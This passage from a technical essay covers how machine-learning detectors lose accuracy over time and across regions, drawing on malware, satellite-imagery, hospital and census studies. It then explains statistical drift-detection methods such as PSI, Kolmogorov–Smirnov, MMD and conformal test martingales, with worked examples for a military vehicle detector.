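Pendlebury and colleagues also scored the detectors on a test set that was 90% malware. That set has so few harmless apps that false alarms hardly affect F1, and recall can be estimated from it. This gives DREBIN a recall of roughly 89% with shuffled data and 45% with time-ordered data. At the realistic share of 10% malware, precision fell much less, from a little over 90% to about 80%. Most of the loss therefore came from missed malware, which people who check only what a detector flags would not have noticed.

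A time-ordered test can still mislead if the share of targets in the data is wrong. When both the training and the test data were 90% malware, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 on the later apps, which suggested that they had lost little accuracy over time. But a program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.95.

### Building a test from the archive

For the vehicle detector, the procedure could go as follows.

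1. Choose a cut-off date and train only on images and labels that existed then. If an analyst corrected a 2022 label in 2024, after learning what a shed contained, the training set should keep the original label. The test set should have the corrected one.
2. Test on images from after the cut-off, at places that do not appear in the training set, with a realistic share of vehicles. The newest images may have to wait until their labels are reliable. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.
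3. Withhold whole regions and whole sensors from training, and test on each of them separately. A random tenth of the images from every region would show only how the detector performs in regions it knows.
4. Repeat the exercise with several cut-off dates and the same amount of training data each time, then plot accuracy against the model's age.
5. Report the score of the worst region, sensor or season beside the average, with the number of images behind it.

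Step 4 requires several cut-off dates because an evaluator cannot tell from a single model whether age or events caused a fall in performance. The figures in this invented example measure recall.

| Training images | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | 88% | 85% | 70% | 80% |
| From 2023 | – | – | 73% | 86% |

Age accounts for only three points of the detector's fall in early 2024, since a newly trained version did almost as badly, perhaps because of unusually heavy snow. With only the first row, the developers might conclude instead that the detector fails after a year. In late 2024 the two versions differed by six points, which is a better guide to the effect of the extra year. If the developers plan to retrain the model regularly, they should include retraining in the test. The extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024),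 found that even retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a similar design for credit risk, with 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They train a baseline model on loans from before 2010, then score it unchanged on each year's loans up to 2018. They also measure the average change in score from one year to the next. This would distinguish a detector that scores 80% every year from one that alternates between 95% and 65%, which has the same average over an even number of years but is much harder to rely on.

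The worst group's score can also mislead. Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 20 regions, and the test includes 50 tiles from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be around 70%. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) describes this problem in a wildlife-camera task, where some locations have only a handful of pictures and a single error can decide the worst score. It therefore averages over the locations with at least 50 pictures. This is risky for intelligence work, because the next crisis may start in the region with the fewest images. It seems better to report the small group's score with its margin of error.

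### A satellite test by year and region

The closest public counterpart to such a test uses the Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images from over 200 countries. The model must assign each image to one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. These are large, fixed structures that nobody is trying to hide, so the task is easier than finding vehicles in a war.

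Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, a set of ten tests for distribution shift. For one of these tests, they trained an image model on 76,863 FMoW pictures from before 2013. They chose its settings using pictures from 2013 to 2015 and tested it on 22,108 pictures from 2016 onwards. For comparison, they also tested it on pictures from before 2013 of places outside the training set.

| Region | Accuracy before 2013 | Accuracy from 2016 |
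|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Average accuracy fell by less than seven points, but accuracy in Africa fell by 37. Africa had been one of the model's best regions, so a test on old images would not have revealed this weakness. The usual worst-region figure drops by 26 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%, which understates the fall in Africa because the lowest score before 2013 came from Europe or Asia. Accuracy was also lower late in the test period, at 48.1% on images from 2017, its last year.

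To check whether the later images were simply harder, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images, half from before 2013 and half from 2013 to 2018, and tested it on the same later images. Its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the first model. Because the test images were the same, this 16-point gap reflects the difference in training data, not the difficulty of the images. The rest of the drop could come from harder images or from a shortage of recent African examples. The developers of the vehicle detector could run the same check on snow. If a version trained partly on snowy images also scores badly on them, more training images may not be enough.

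Koh and colleagues looked for the cause of the fall in accuracy on African images. They found no sharp change when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014. The small number of training images does not explain the fall either, because Oceania also had few and the model kept most of its accuracy there. The mix of buildings is a likelier cause, since the African images include many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities. However, that difference alone did not reduce accuracy before 2013. The large gap between regions appeared only when the model was tested on later images from a region less well represented in its training data, so a developer who tested the effects of time and place separately could have missed it.

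*WILDS* cannot show how often shifts do this much damage, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy fell. They also list datasets in which a real shift did not appreciably reduce accuracy, including datasets for object recognition by self-driving cars in different places and for rating product reviews over time.

Later work has refined the geographic part of the test. *OT on the Map* (2026) uses only FMoW images from 2016 and 2017, which largely removes the effect of time, and compares 25 countries or regions instead of continents because continents vary so much internally. A military tester would probably want even finer divisions, since a desert and a river delta in the same country can differ more than two neighbouring countries do. Researchers in this field now also commonly report the worst group's result alongside the average. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness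 to Geographic Shifts* (2025), for example, gives both for FMoW and for the task of estimating wealth from satellite images.

### How accuracy changes as a model ages

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, compared six tasks by training a model on earlier data and testing it on later data. The scores are accuracy for every task except predicting deaths in hospital, which uses AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

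| Task | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a school yearbook photo | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in a satellite image (FMoW) | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the table's figures, which are for ordinary training, give a drop of about 15% of the original score. FMoW's score falls less here than in *WILDS*. This is expected because the training images here run to 2015 instead of stopping before 2013, though the two tests differ in other ways.

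The decline was not always steady. The yearbook model, trained on photos from before 1970, did better on pupils from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. A developer who plotted only the first decade and extended the line would have predicted the wrong result. As in *WILDS*, the selection of tasks exaggerates the problem, because Yao and colleagues included only tasks with a substantial loss of accuracy. They also required the loss to be gradual.

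A much-quoted claim is that 91% of models degrade over time. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who applied four standard kinds of model to 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. The models predicted numbers such as tomorrow's temperature, a patient's waiting time, a flight's delay or a share price. In 20,000 simulated deployments, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. They then divided the later error by the error at training time:

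relative error = MSE(t₀ + age) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome, and t₀ is the date of training. A relative error of 1 means the error has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs but do not say how large a rise in error counts as degradation. They use a threshold of 2 only for a later chart of two example datasets. The 91% could therefore include rises too small for a user to care about. Of the 32 datasets, 26 were US airports or US company shares, which tend to have their good and bad periods together, so the pairs are far from independent. None of the tasks involved images or classification.

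Their individual curves are more useful than the total. On one weather dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then quickly got worse, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, which an average would hide. A weather model trained on three months of data had larger seasonal swings in its error than one trained on a full year. For the vehicle detector, this suggests testing each candidate model separately and training on at least a full year of data.

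Vela and colleagues found that error rose even where the data looked stable, which is evidence that a chart of the data can look reassuring while a model is getting worse. They also argue from this that ageing is a different phenomenon from drift. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because a fixed model's expected error would stay the same if the joint distribution P(X,Y) did. The researchers had excluded abrupt changes in the quantity that the models predicted, but its relation to the inputs could still have changed.

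### Large pretrained models

The image models in *WILDS* and *Wild-Time* are old designs. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge, varied dataset, and adapt it to their task with a smaller labelled set. This broad training should make new terrain less of a problem.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests foundation models for satellite imagery by simulating atmospheric interference or a degraded sensor in images of familiar scenes from familiar sensors. Despite their broad training, models that performed almost identically on clean images lost both accuracy and calibration, and their ranking changed substantially under most of the conditions. An agency that chose the model with the best score on clean images might therefore not get the best one for haze.

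The study calls these changes "near" shifts, as opposed to the "far" shift of a different region or sensor. Its results provide little evidence of how the same models would perform after five years or in a new country, which matters more to an agency preparing for a crisis.

Foundation models also make a time-based test harder to run properly. If a model's original training data included images from 2023, then images from that year are not a fair test, even if the developers add only images from 2022 or earlier. The same applies to a withheld region. Images without military labels reveal less than labelled ones, but they can still teach the model what the region looks like. The safest test data are images taken after the model's release or images that were never public. Intelligence agencies have an advantage because their archives contain many images that were never public.

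### Evidence from hospitals

Medicine has some of the best-documented evidence of model decay in high-stakes work. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, separate two problems that people often confuse. A model may fail when it is used at another hospital, where the patients and equipment differ. It may also get worse at its original hospital as treatments and patients change.

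One of the *WILDS* tests shows the first problem. A model learned to recognise breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals, then was tested on images from a new hospital. Its accuracy was 93% at the original hospitals and 70% at the new one, probably mainly because laboratories stain tissue differently. The model's age did not cause the drop, and retraining it every month on images from the original hospitals would not have prepared it for the new hospital's stain.

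The hospital-death task in *Wild-Time* shows the second problem, because its records come from a single hospital in Boston. Each of the more than 200,000 records lists the diagnosis and treatment codes for one admission. Yao and colleagues trained a model on admissions from 2008 to 2013 and used it to predict which patients in the following years would die in hospital. The AUC fell from 90.9% to 72.9%, and in the worst later period it was 65.8%. Scores on the later patients are imprecise, with a standard deviation of nine points across three training runs. To protect patients' privacy, the records give only a three-year range for each admission, so nobody can tell whether the fall was sudden. US hospitals also changed their system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so part of the loss may come from changes in record-keeping rather than in medicine.

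Other studies found slower decay. Guan and colleagues describe one that used 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018 to track four models for predicting deaths after emergency admission. The models remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. Ten-fold cross-validation poorly predicted their long-term performance. Five models for predicting the risks of heart surgery also got worse on British data from 2012 to 2019.

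Calibration can worsen before accuracy does. Another study in the review followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, so their AUC was stable, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched patients' outcomes. This happened because both the frequency of the injury and its relationship to the risk factors had changed. The vehicle detector's confidence scores became similarly unreliable when vehicles became rare, so the plot against age should include a separate curve for calibration.

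Most of this evidence comes from replaying stored records, much as in the tests described above, and not from watching a tool in daily use. In daily use, doctors act on a tool's warnings. If a warning leads them to save a patient whom the tool rated likely to die, the prediction turns out wrong, and a replay of old records cannot reproduce this effect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

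In an invented example, developers trained a vehicle detector on images of region A from 2022. They need four scores to separate the effect of place on its accuracy from the effect of time.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 90% | 84% |
| Region B | 75% | 60% |

Accuracy falls by 6 points when only the time changes, by 15 when only the place changes, and by 30 when both change, more than the two separate losses combined. The developers need images of region B before the tool is used there to address the 15-point loss, and more recent images of region A to address the 6-point loss. Without the fourth score, they would have added the two losses and expected an accuracy of about 69% in region B in 2024. They can fill in the right-hand column for region B only if someone has been collecting and labelling images there before the tool is in use.

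### Changes with no precedent in the archive

A test on past data can reveal a weakness only if the archive contains data that exposes it. If the archive contains no oblique views, the test cannot predict a failure like the one in the Air Force's missile experiment. The published ageing curves have the same limit by design, since Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes and Yao and colleagues looked for gradual ones. The curves therefore don't show how models decay when conditions change suddenly, as in the first days of a war.

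Deploying a tool can itself change the data in ways that the archive does not show. An army has no reason to hide its trucks from a detector until it knows that one is searching for them, so earlier images show only trucks that were not hidden from the tool. Malware is a partial exception, because detectors have been in use for decades and an archive of malicious apps already contains their authors' attempts to evade earlier detectors. A military archive is more likely to contain such attempts if it covers a war in which both sides used automatic detection.

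Developers can fill some of the gaps by photographing their own trucks under nets, setting up inflatable decoys or adding artificial haze to old images. But Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image test but consistently reduced it on real satellite images. Photographs of real trucks under real nets avoid this problem, but they cover only the hiding methods that developers have thought of.

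## Detecting a change in the inputs

A deployed tool's inputs are available immediately, but the right answers, or labels, may arrive months later or never. Teams that lack labels often track changes in the inputs and predictions instead, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications. A change in the inputs is a reason to check whether accuracy has fallen, but it does not prove that it has.

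Most detection methods compare a stored sample of inputs with a sample collected later and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. A team has to choose the stored sample, the collection period, the property to compare, the formula for calculating the difference and the threshold. Two sensible sets of choices can give opposite results for the same inputs.

### The reference set

The reference set is the stored data with which the software compares new inputs. Training images are often a poor choice, for two reasons. Developers tend to include extra examples of rare targets, so a comparison with ordinary new images would raise an alarm every day from the first. A neural network also usually gives higher confidence scores to images it was trained on, so its scores on new images can differ even if the images do not. Images that the developers held back for testing avoid the second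 problem. Images from the tool's first weeks in service avoid both problems, provided somebody has checked that the tool was working then.

Comparing new images only with those from the first weeks can miss a change that came with the deployment itself. If the vehicle detector goes straight from the desert to the jungle, its first images in service are all of jungle, and later jungle images will match them. The team should therefore also compare the first images from any new deployment with the held-back test images.

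A team could keep replacing the reference set, for example by comparing each week with the week before. This works for sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If a clouding lens makes the average image 1% darker each week, no two successive weeks look very different, but after half a year the images have lost almost a quarter of their brightness.

The reference set should match the season, region and sensor of the new data. If it covers a whole year, ordinary January data will contain far more snow than the reference set and trigger an alarm every winter. Comparing January with earlier Januaries avoids this, but it divides the archive into smaller reference sets and requires data from at least one earlier January.

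### The time window

A window is the batch of new inputs that the software compares with the reference set, such as one day's images or the latest 500. With a short window, the software can detect a change quickly, but the window contains few images, so random variation can mask a real change. A longer window contains more images but mixes those from before the change with those from after it. If a software update makes every image brighter from Monday morning, only a seventh of a seven-day window consists of brighter images by Monday evening, so the measured difference is about a seventh of its eventual size.

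A window with a fixed number of images makes results easier to compare, but the time it covers varies. In a crisis, when drones fly constantly, 500 images might come from a single afternoon and would differ from a month of reference images simply because none shows the ground at night. With a fixed duration, the number of images varies instead, and a cloudy week may yield only 20 usable ones.

### What to compare

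A greyscale tile 100 pixels wide and 100 high consists of 10,000 numbers. Comparing tiles pixel by pixel is slow and reveals little, because the same position may show sand in one tile and part of a truck in the next. Software therefore usually reduces each tile to a few properties before comparing it with others.

Simple measurements such as brightness, sharpness and viewing angle are easy to understand. If an alarm is triggered because images from one satellite have become darker, an engineer knows where to start looking. But these measurements don't capture most of an image's content, so a desert full of trucks can be as bright as an empty one.

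An embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image, captures much more of the content. The team can take it from the vehicle detector itself or from a general-purpose image model. It is harder to interpret, since an engineer can't tell directly from an alarm about the 57th number what changed in the images. It also reflects only the features that the network learned to represent.

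The model's own scores take no extra computation to obtain, because the tool calculates them anyway. The team can compare the scores themselves or count how often the model predicts each class. *Detecting shifts in your data*, by Mejia and Gornet, describes a counting method from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA helped to set up. The software keeps a running tally of the predicted classes and calculates a drift score that rises as their proportions move away from those in the training data. Mejia and Gornet tested the method on handwritten digits after removing some of the zeros, and they call it far from the state of the art.

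DataEval can instead track how uncertain a classifier is, using the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the classes. Entropy is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and low when one class has almost all the probability. This method ignores changes that don't affect the classifier's confidence, such as a harmless change in lighting, but it also misses inputs that the classifier gets wrong with full confidence. If a camouflage net makes a truck look exactly like bare ground to the classifier, the truck's tile will have the same low entropy as an empty one.

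In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared several ways of reducing images to fewer values before testing them for a shift. They point out that many different images can reduce to the same values, so the images can change while the reduced values stay the same. They thought this very unlikely to happen by accident, but an intelligence agency also has to expect deliberate attacks, and they did not present their approach as a defence against those.

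### Measuring the difference

A two-sample test checks statistically whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. It usually produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distribution has not changed. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose the team records the average brightness of each image and divides the reference set into four bins of equal size. The new images are brighter.

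| Brightness | Reference share | New share | Reference, cumulative | New, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Fairly dark | 25% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Fairly bright | 25% | 30% | 75% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Brightest | 25% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, adds up a term for each bin:

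PSI = Σ (new share − reference share) × ln(new share / reference share)

The terms are 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.070, which add up to 0.23. The darkest bin contributes more than half the total because its share has changed by the largest factor. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold, so these images would trigger an alarm.

PSI does not detect changes within a bin or depend on the order of the bins. If the new shares were 30%, 10%, 40% and 20%, from darkest to brightest, the index would still be 0.23, although the images would not have become consistently brighter or darker. An empty bin makes the logarithm infinite, so software has to substitute a small number, and the choice of number can change the result.

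The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative shares:

KS = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

F(x) is the share of images with a brightness of x or less. The largest gap in the table is 0.20, at the boundary between the two middle bins. With the individual measurements, the test would check every brightness, not just the boundaries, so it might find a slightly larger gap. For the rearranged shares, the largest gap at a boundary is only 0.10.

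The KS test is weak at the extremes of a distribution. If a faulty sensor turned 1% of images completely white, the gap would be at most 0.01. For rare events such as unusual weather, DataEval recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the extremes. For slow changes such as an ageing sensor, it recommends the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps at all points instead of taking only the largest.

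PSI and the KS test also examine one property at a time, so they miss changes in how properties relate. Suppose half the reference tiles are bright in both visible and infrared light, and the other half are dark in both. After a processing error, half are bright only in visible light and half only in infrared. In each type of light, half the tiles are still bright, so PSI and the KS statistic are both zero.

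Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole images or embeddings. It uses a function, called a kernel, that measures how similar two of them are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. The kernel is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for items much further apart than σ. With r and r′ for two different reference images and s and s′ for two different new ones,

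MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(r, s)

If the distribution has not changed, a new image is on average as similar to the reference images as it is to other new ones, and MMD is close to zero. To judge whether an MMD value is large, the software pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups many times and calculates MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original value.

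MMD with this kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but in practice its sensitivity depends on σ. If σ is far too large, all images count as similar, and if it is far too small, none do. MMD can also miss a change in one property when hundreds of others have not changed. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so ten times as many images require about a hundred times as much computation.

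A classifier two-sample test trains a second model to tell reference images from new ones. In the version Rabanser and colleagues describe, the classifier is trained on half of each set and tested on the rest. If the distribution has not changed, its accuracy should be about 50%. An alarm at the 5% significance level requires an accuracy of about 56% with 200 test images and about 52% with 2,000. DataEval instead uses the classifier's AUC, which is about 0.50 when the classifier does no better than chance.

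People can also use the method to see what has changed, by looking at the images that the classifier most confidently labels as new. But the method needs enough images to train a classifier, and it misses patterns that the classifier is too simple to represent. For example, a logistic regression that adds separate effects of visible and infrared brightness would miss the processing error described above, while a model built from decision trees could detect it. A powerful classifier, however, can also pick up irrelevant differences. If the new image files are slightly more compressed, it may separate them from the old ones almost perfectly.

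### Setting the alarm threshold

For two samples of n and m images, the KS threshold at the 5% level is approximately

1.36 × √((n + m) / nm)

Applied to the brightness example, with its gap of 0.20, the formula gives these verdicts.

| Images on each side | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | No alarm |
| 500 | 0.09 | Alarm |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | Alarm |

The change in brightness is the same in every row, so only the sample size determines whether the test raises an alarm. The test starts to raise one when each sample has about 93 images. With 100,000 images, it would also raise an alarm if the share of images in the darkest bin rose from 25% to 25.7%, a change that is unlikely to matter.

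PSI's usual threshold of 0.2 is not adjusted for sample size, which causes false alarms in small samples. Even if the distribution has not changed, random variation produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With four bins and 50 images in each sample, that average is 0.12, and PSI will exceed 0.2 about one time in six. With 500 images in each sample, PSI will almost never exceed 0.2.

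A sensible rule for large samples is to require both a small p-value and a difference big enough to matter, such as a KS gap of at least 0.10. DataEval includes a similar requirement in a detector that measures how badly a neural network reconstructs new images. The detector's formula treats any sample of more than 75 images as if it contained 75, so above that size the average error must always rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm.

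Thresholds also affect the choice of window. Suppose 500 images arrive each day and the reference set is the same size as the window. Ignoring random variation, a sudden change has these effects.

| | One-day window | Seven-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Alarm after a gap of 0.20 appears | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| Alarm after a gap of 0.05 appears | None | Day 5 |

All these thresholds assume that the inputs are independent. Satellite tiles often are not, since hundreds may come from one image and share its light, haze and viewing angle. If 500 tiles come from only five images, they may contain little more information about brightness than five measurements. With five independent measurements on each side, even a gap of 0.80 would not be significant at the 5% level. A test that treats the tiles as 500 independent measurements can therefore raise an alarm because of haze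 in a few images.

The team can set the threshold more reliably by calculating the statistic for every past window in which the tool was working normally, then choosing a value that only 1% of those windows exceeded. This threshold reflects the haze and the similarity between neighbouring tiles found in real data. The method needs a long archive, however, because two years of daily windows include only about seven above the threshold.

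These tests have particular difficulty with rare targets. If a change affects only 1% of tiles, it can alter the cumulative share at any brightness or model score by at most 0.01. A gap that small reaches the KS threshold only with about 37,000 independent tiles on each side. In the earlier example of trucks under nets, 200 of 10,000 tiles contained vehicles and the nets halved the detector's recall. With 10,000 tiles on each side, the KS threshold is 0.019, so a test on all the scores would probably miss the change. A test on the share of flagged tiles would be more likely to detect it. That share fell from 6.7% to 5.8%, and if the tiles are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

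### Repeated tests

DataEval's *Drift*, an older page of its documentation, advises teams to analyse all new data that a deployed model processes. This can mean a lot of tests. A team that checks ten properties in each of five regions runs 50 tests a day. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The team would get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day. Singh warns that when alarms are frequent, engineers start to ignore them or switch the monitoring off.

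The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests then uses a level of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls to about 5%. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. With 500 images on each side, it raises the KS threshold from 0.086 to about 0.12, so the brightness example would still trigger an alarm, but a gap of 0.10 no longer would. At 5% a day, the team would still get false alarms on about 18 days a year. To limit the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the team would have to divide the original level by 18,250, the number of tests in a year, which would raise the KS threshold to about 0.16.

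A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual procedure sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.1%, the next with 0.2% and so on up to 5%. It then raises an alarm for the largest p-value that passes and for all smaller ones. If many properties have changed at once, it finds more of them than Bonferroni does. DataEval suggests Bonferroni when a change in any single property would require action, and the false discovery rate when the aim is to identify which properties have changed.

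Another option is to wait until the same test raises an alarm on two successive days. For independent tests at the 5% level, this reduces the chance of a false alarm over each pair of days from 5% to 0.25% per test, and the chance of at least one among all 50 tests is about 12%. It also delays detection by a day. The two windows must contain different images, since two seven-day windows that end a day apart have six days in common.

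### Tests that allow continuous checking

These corrections do not suit a team that wants to check after every image. If software adds each new image to a growing sample and repeats an ordinary 5% test, it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on the conformal test martingale, a method designed for continuous checking. A martingale is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value equals the current one, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

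Applied to the inputs alone, the method works as follows.

1. Measure how strange each new image is, for example by the distance from its embedding to the nearest one in the reference set.
2. Calculate a p-value, here the share of images, including the new one, that are at least as strange. The software breaks ties at random. If nothing has changed, the new image is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
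3. Start with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each image, choose a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1, using only earlier p-values. After the image arrives, multiply the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches a chosen value c.

A bet of −1 pays off when images are strange. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can make money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits how often luck can produce a large gain:

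P(the stake ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the software runs or how often anyone checks the result. If the images become stranger, the stake can grow quickly, but each bet can multiply it by at most 1.5, so an alarm needs at least 12 images.

A guarantee that covers all future time makes the test slower to react, so Prinster and colleagues also describe a version that guarantees only a minimum average number of images before the first false alarm. In their tests the minimum was 20,000. For a tool that receives 500 images a day, that would be an average of at least 40 days.

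The speed measurements come from experiments in which the software also had the labels. On three sets of real records, the method took an average of 115 to 192 examples to detect concept drift, while an earlier method with a comparable guarantee took 475 to 813. The input-only version needs no labels, but it cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the order of the images carries no information if nothing has changed. Drone video violates that assumption every evening because the images get darker. The stake would grow, and the software would raise an alarm about a normal daily change. The team could avoid this by comparing evening images only with a reference set of evening images, or by feeding the method a random selection from each full day.

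*WATCH* adds a way to tolerate mild changes. It gives more weight to reference data that resemble the new inputs, and it raises an alarm only if the weighted data still do not match. In one test, Prinster and colleagues slightly brightened fewer than half of the photographs, and the standard method raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. When they strongly brightened 70% of the photographs, the weighted method raised an alarm too. The weighted method needs labels. Its original theorem was missing a condition, but Prinster and colleagues have since corrected it and say their experiments are unaffected.

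### How the detectors compare

*Failing Loudly* was an early broad comparison of these methods on images. Rabanser and colleagues used two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing one class. They then tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level. The table gives the share of changes that each method detected. The KS tests include a Bonferroni correction.

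| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's class scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Using the model's own scores worked best overall, and is convenient because every classifier produces them. But with 1,000 images, it still missed 30% of the changes. It detected only 54% of changes that affected a tenth of the images, and 40% of those that removed images from one class. Both cases resemble a change in rare military targets, though that would usually affect an even smaller share of the data.

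Rabanser and colleagues also tested the digit collection's official split into training and test images, which researchers had assumed was random. They found a significant difference between the two sets, with the sixes in the training set leaning slightly further to the right. The difference was harmless, but it shows how easily a sensitive test can detect a difference in data that experts consider unchanged.

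The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its images were tiny, most of its changes were artificial, and it tested each sample once instead of checking a stream of data day after day.

Singh simulated daily checking with about 30,000 census records, each with 14 properties such as age and occupation. In one experiment nothing changed for 30 days, so every alarm was false. In another, with batches of 200 records, the ages rose gradually by up to 20 years over ten days. Singh repeated each experiment five times and reported the averages.

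| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Days of drift detected, ages up by 5 years | Days of drift detected, ages up by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, ten bins | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI result is believable. When 50 records are sorted into ten bins and compared with a large reference set, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for each property. With 14 properties, at least one is almost certain to exceed 0.2. Using PSI on small batches therefore requires fewer bins or a higher threshold.

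MMD's failure to detect a 20-year rise in age may be due more to the set-up than to the method. Singh's list of preparation steps does not include rescaling the properties to a common scale. One column holds census weights that run into the hundreds of thousands, and without rescaling it would mask a change of 20 in another column.

The false-alarm counts for the KS test look too low. Testing 14 independent properties at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days, or 15 in 30, but Singh found fewer than one. Singh reports in the abstract that a Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it, perhaps because the software corrected for multiple tests by default. Even a corrected 5% test should have raised about 1.5 alarms in 30 days. The stated corrected level of 0.007 is also wrong, since 0.05 divided by 14 is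 0.0036. The study is therefore weak evidence that the KS test rarely raises false alarms, though it is good evidence against using PSI with small batches.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) describes a situation closer to the vehicle detector's. Almansour and Tonguz trained three neural networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on two others, using only classes that the collections shared. Every network was less accurate on both new collections. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of them, and the best network's largest drop was from 99% to 91%.

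They then tested detectors from two public software libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, using the networks' embeddings. Detection generally improved with window size. With the smallest network, the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16 images, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of difference, needed larger windows. The results also varied with the network and the collection, so a team could not safely pick a detector from this study without testing it on its own images.

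The study's main measure is the share of shifted windows that a detector flags. A detector that flagged every window would score 100%, so finding the best detector also requires each one's false-alarm rate. The collections also differ in many ways at once, so they are easier to tell apart than two successive months of data from the same satellite.

Almansour and Tonguz also tried scoring each image separately, which would suit a drone that has no time to collect a full window of images. Most of these methods took less than a millisecond per image on a graphics processor. In the experiment with the smallest network and the larger fall in accuracy, the methods had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. With AUCs this low, a single image is poor evidence of a shift, although the scores of many images together can still reveal one.

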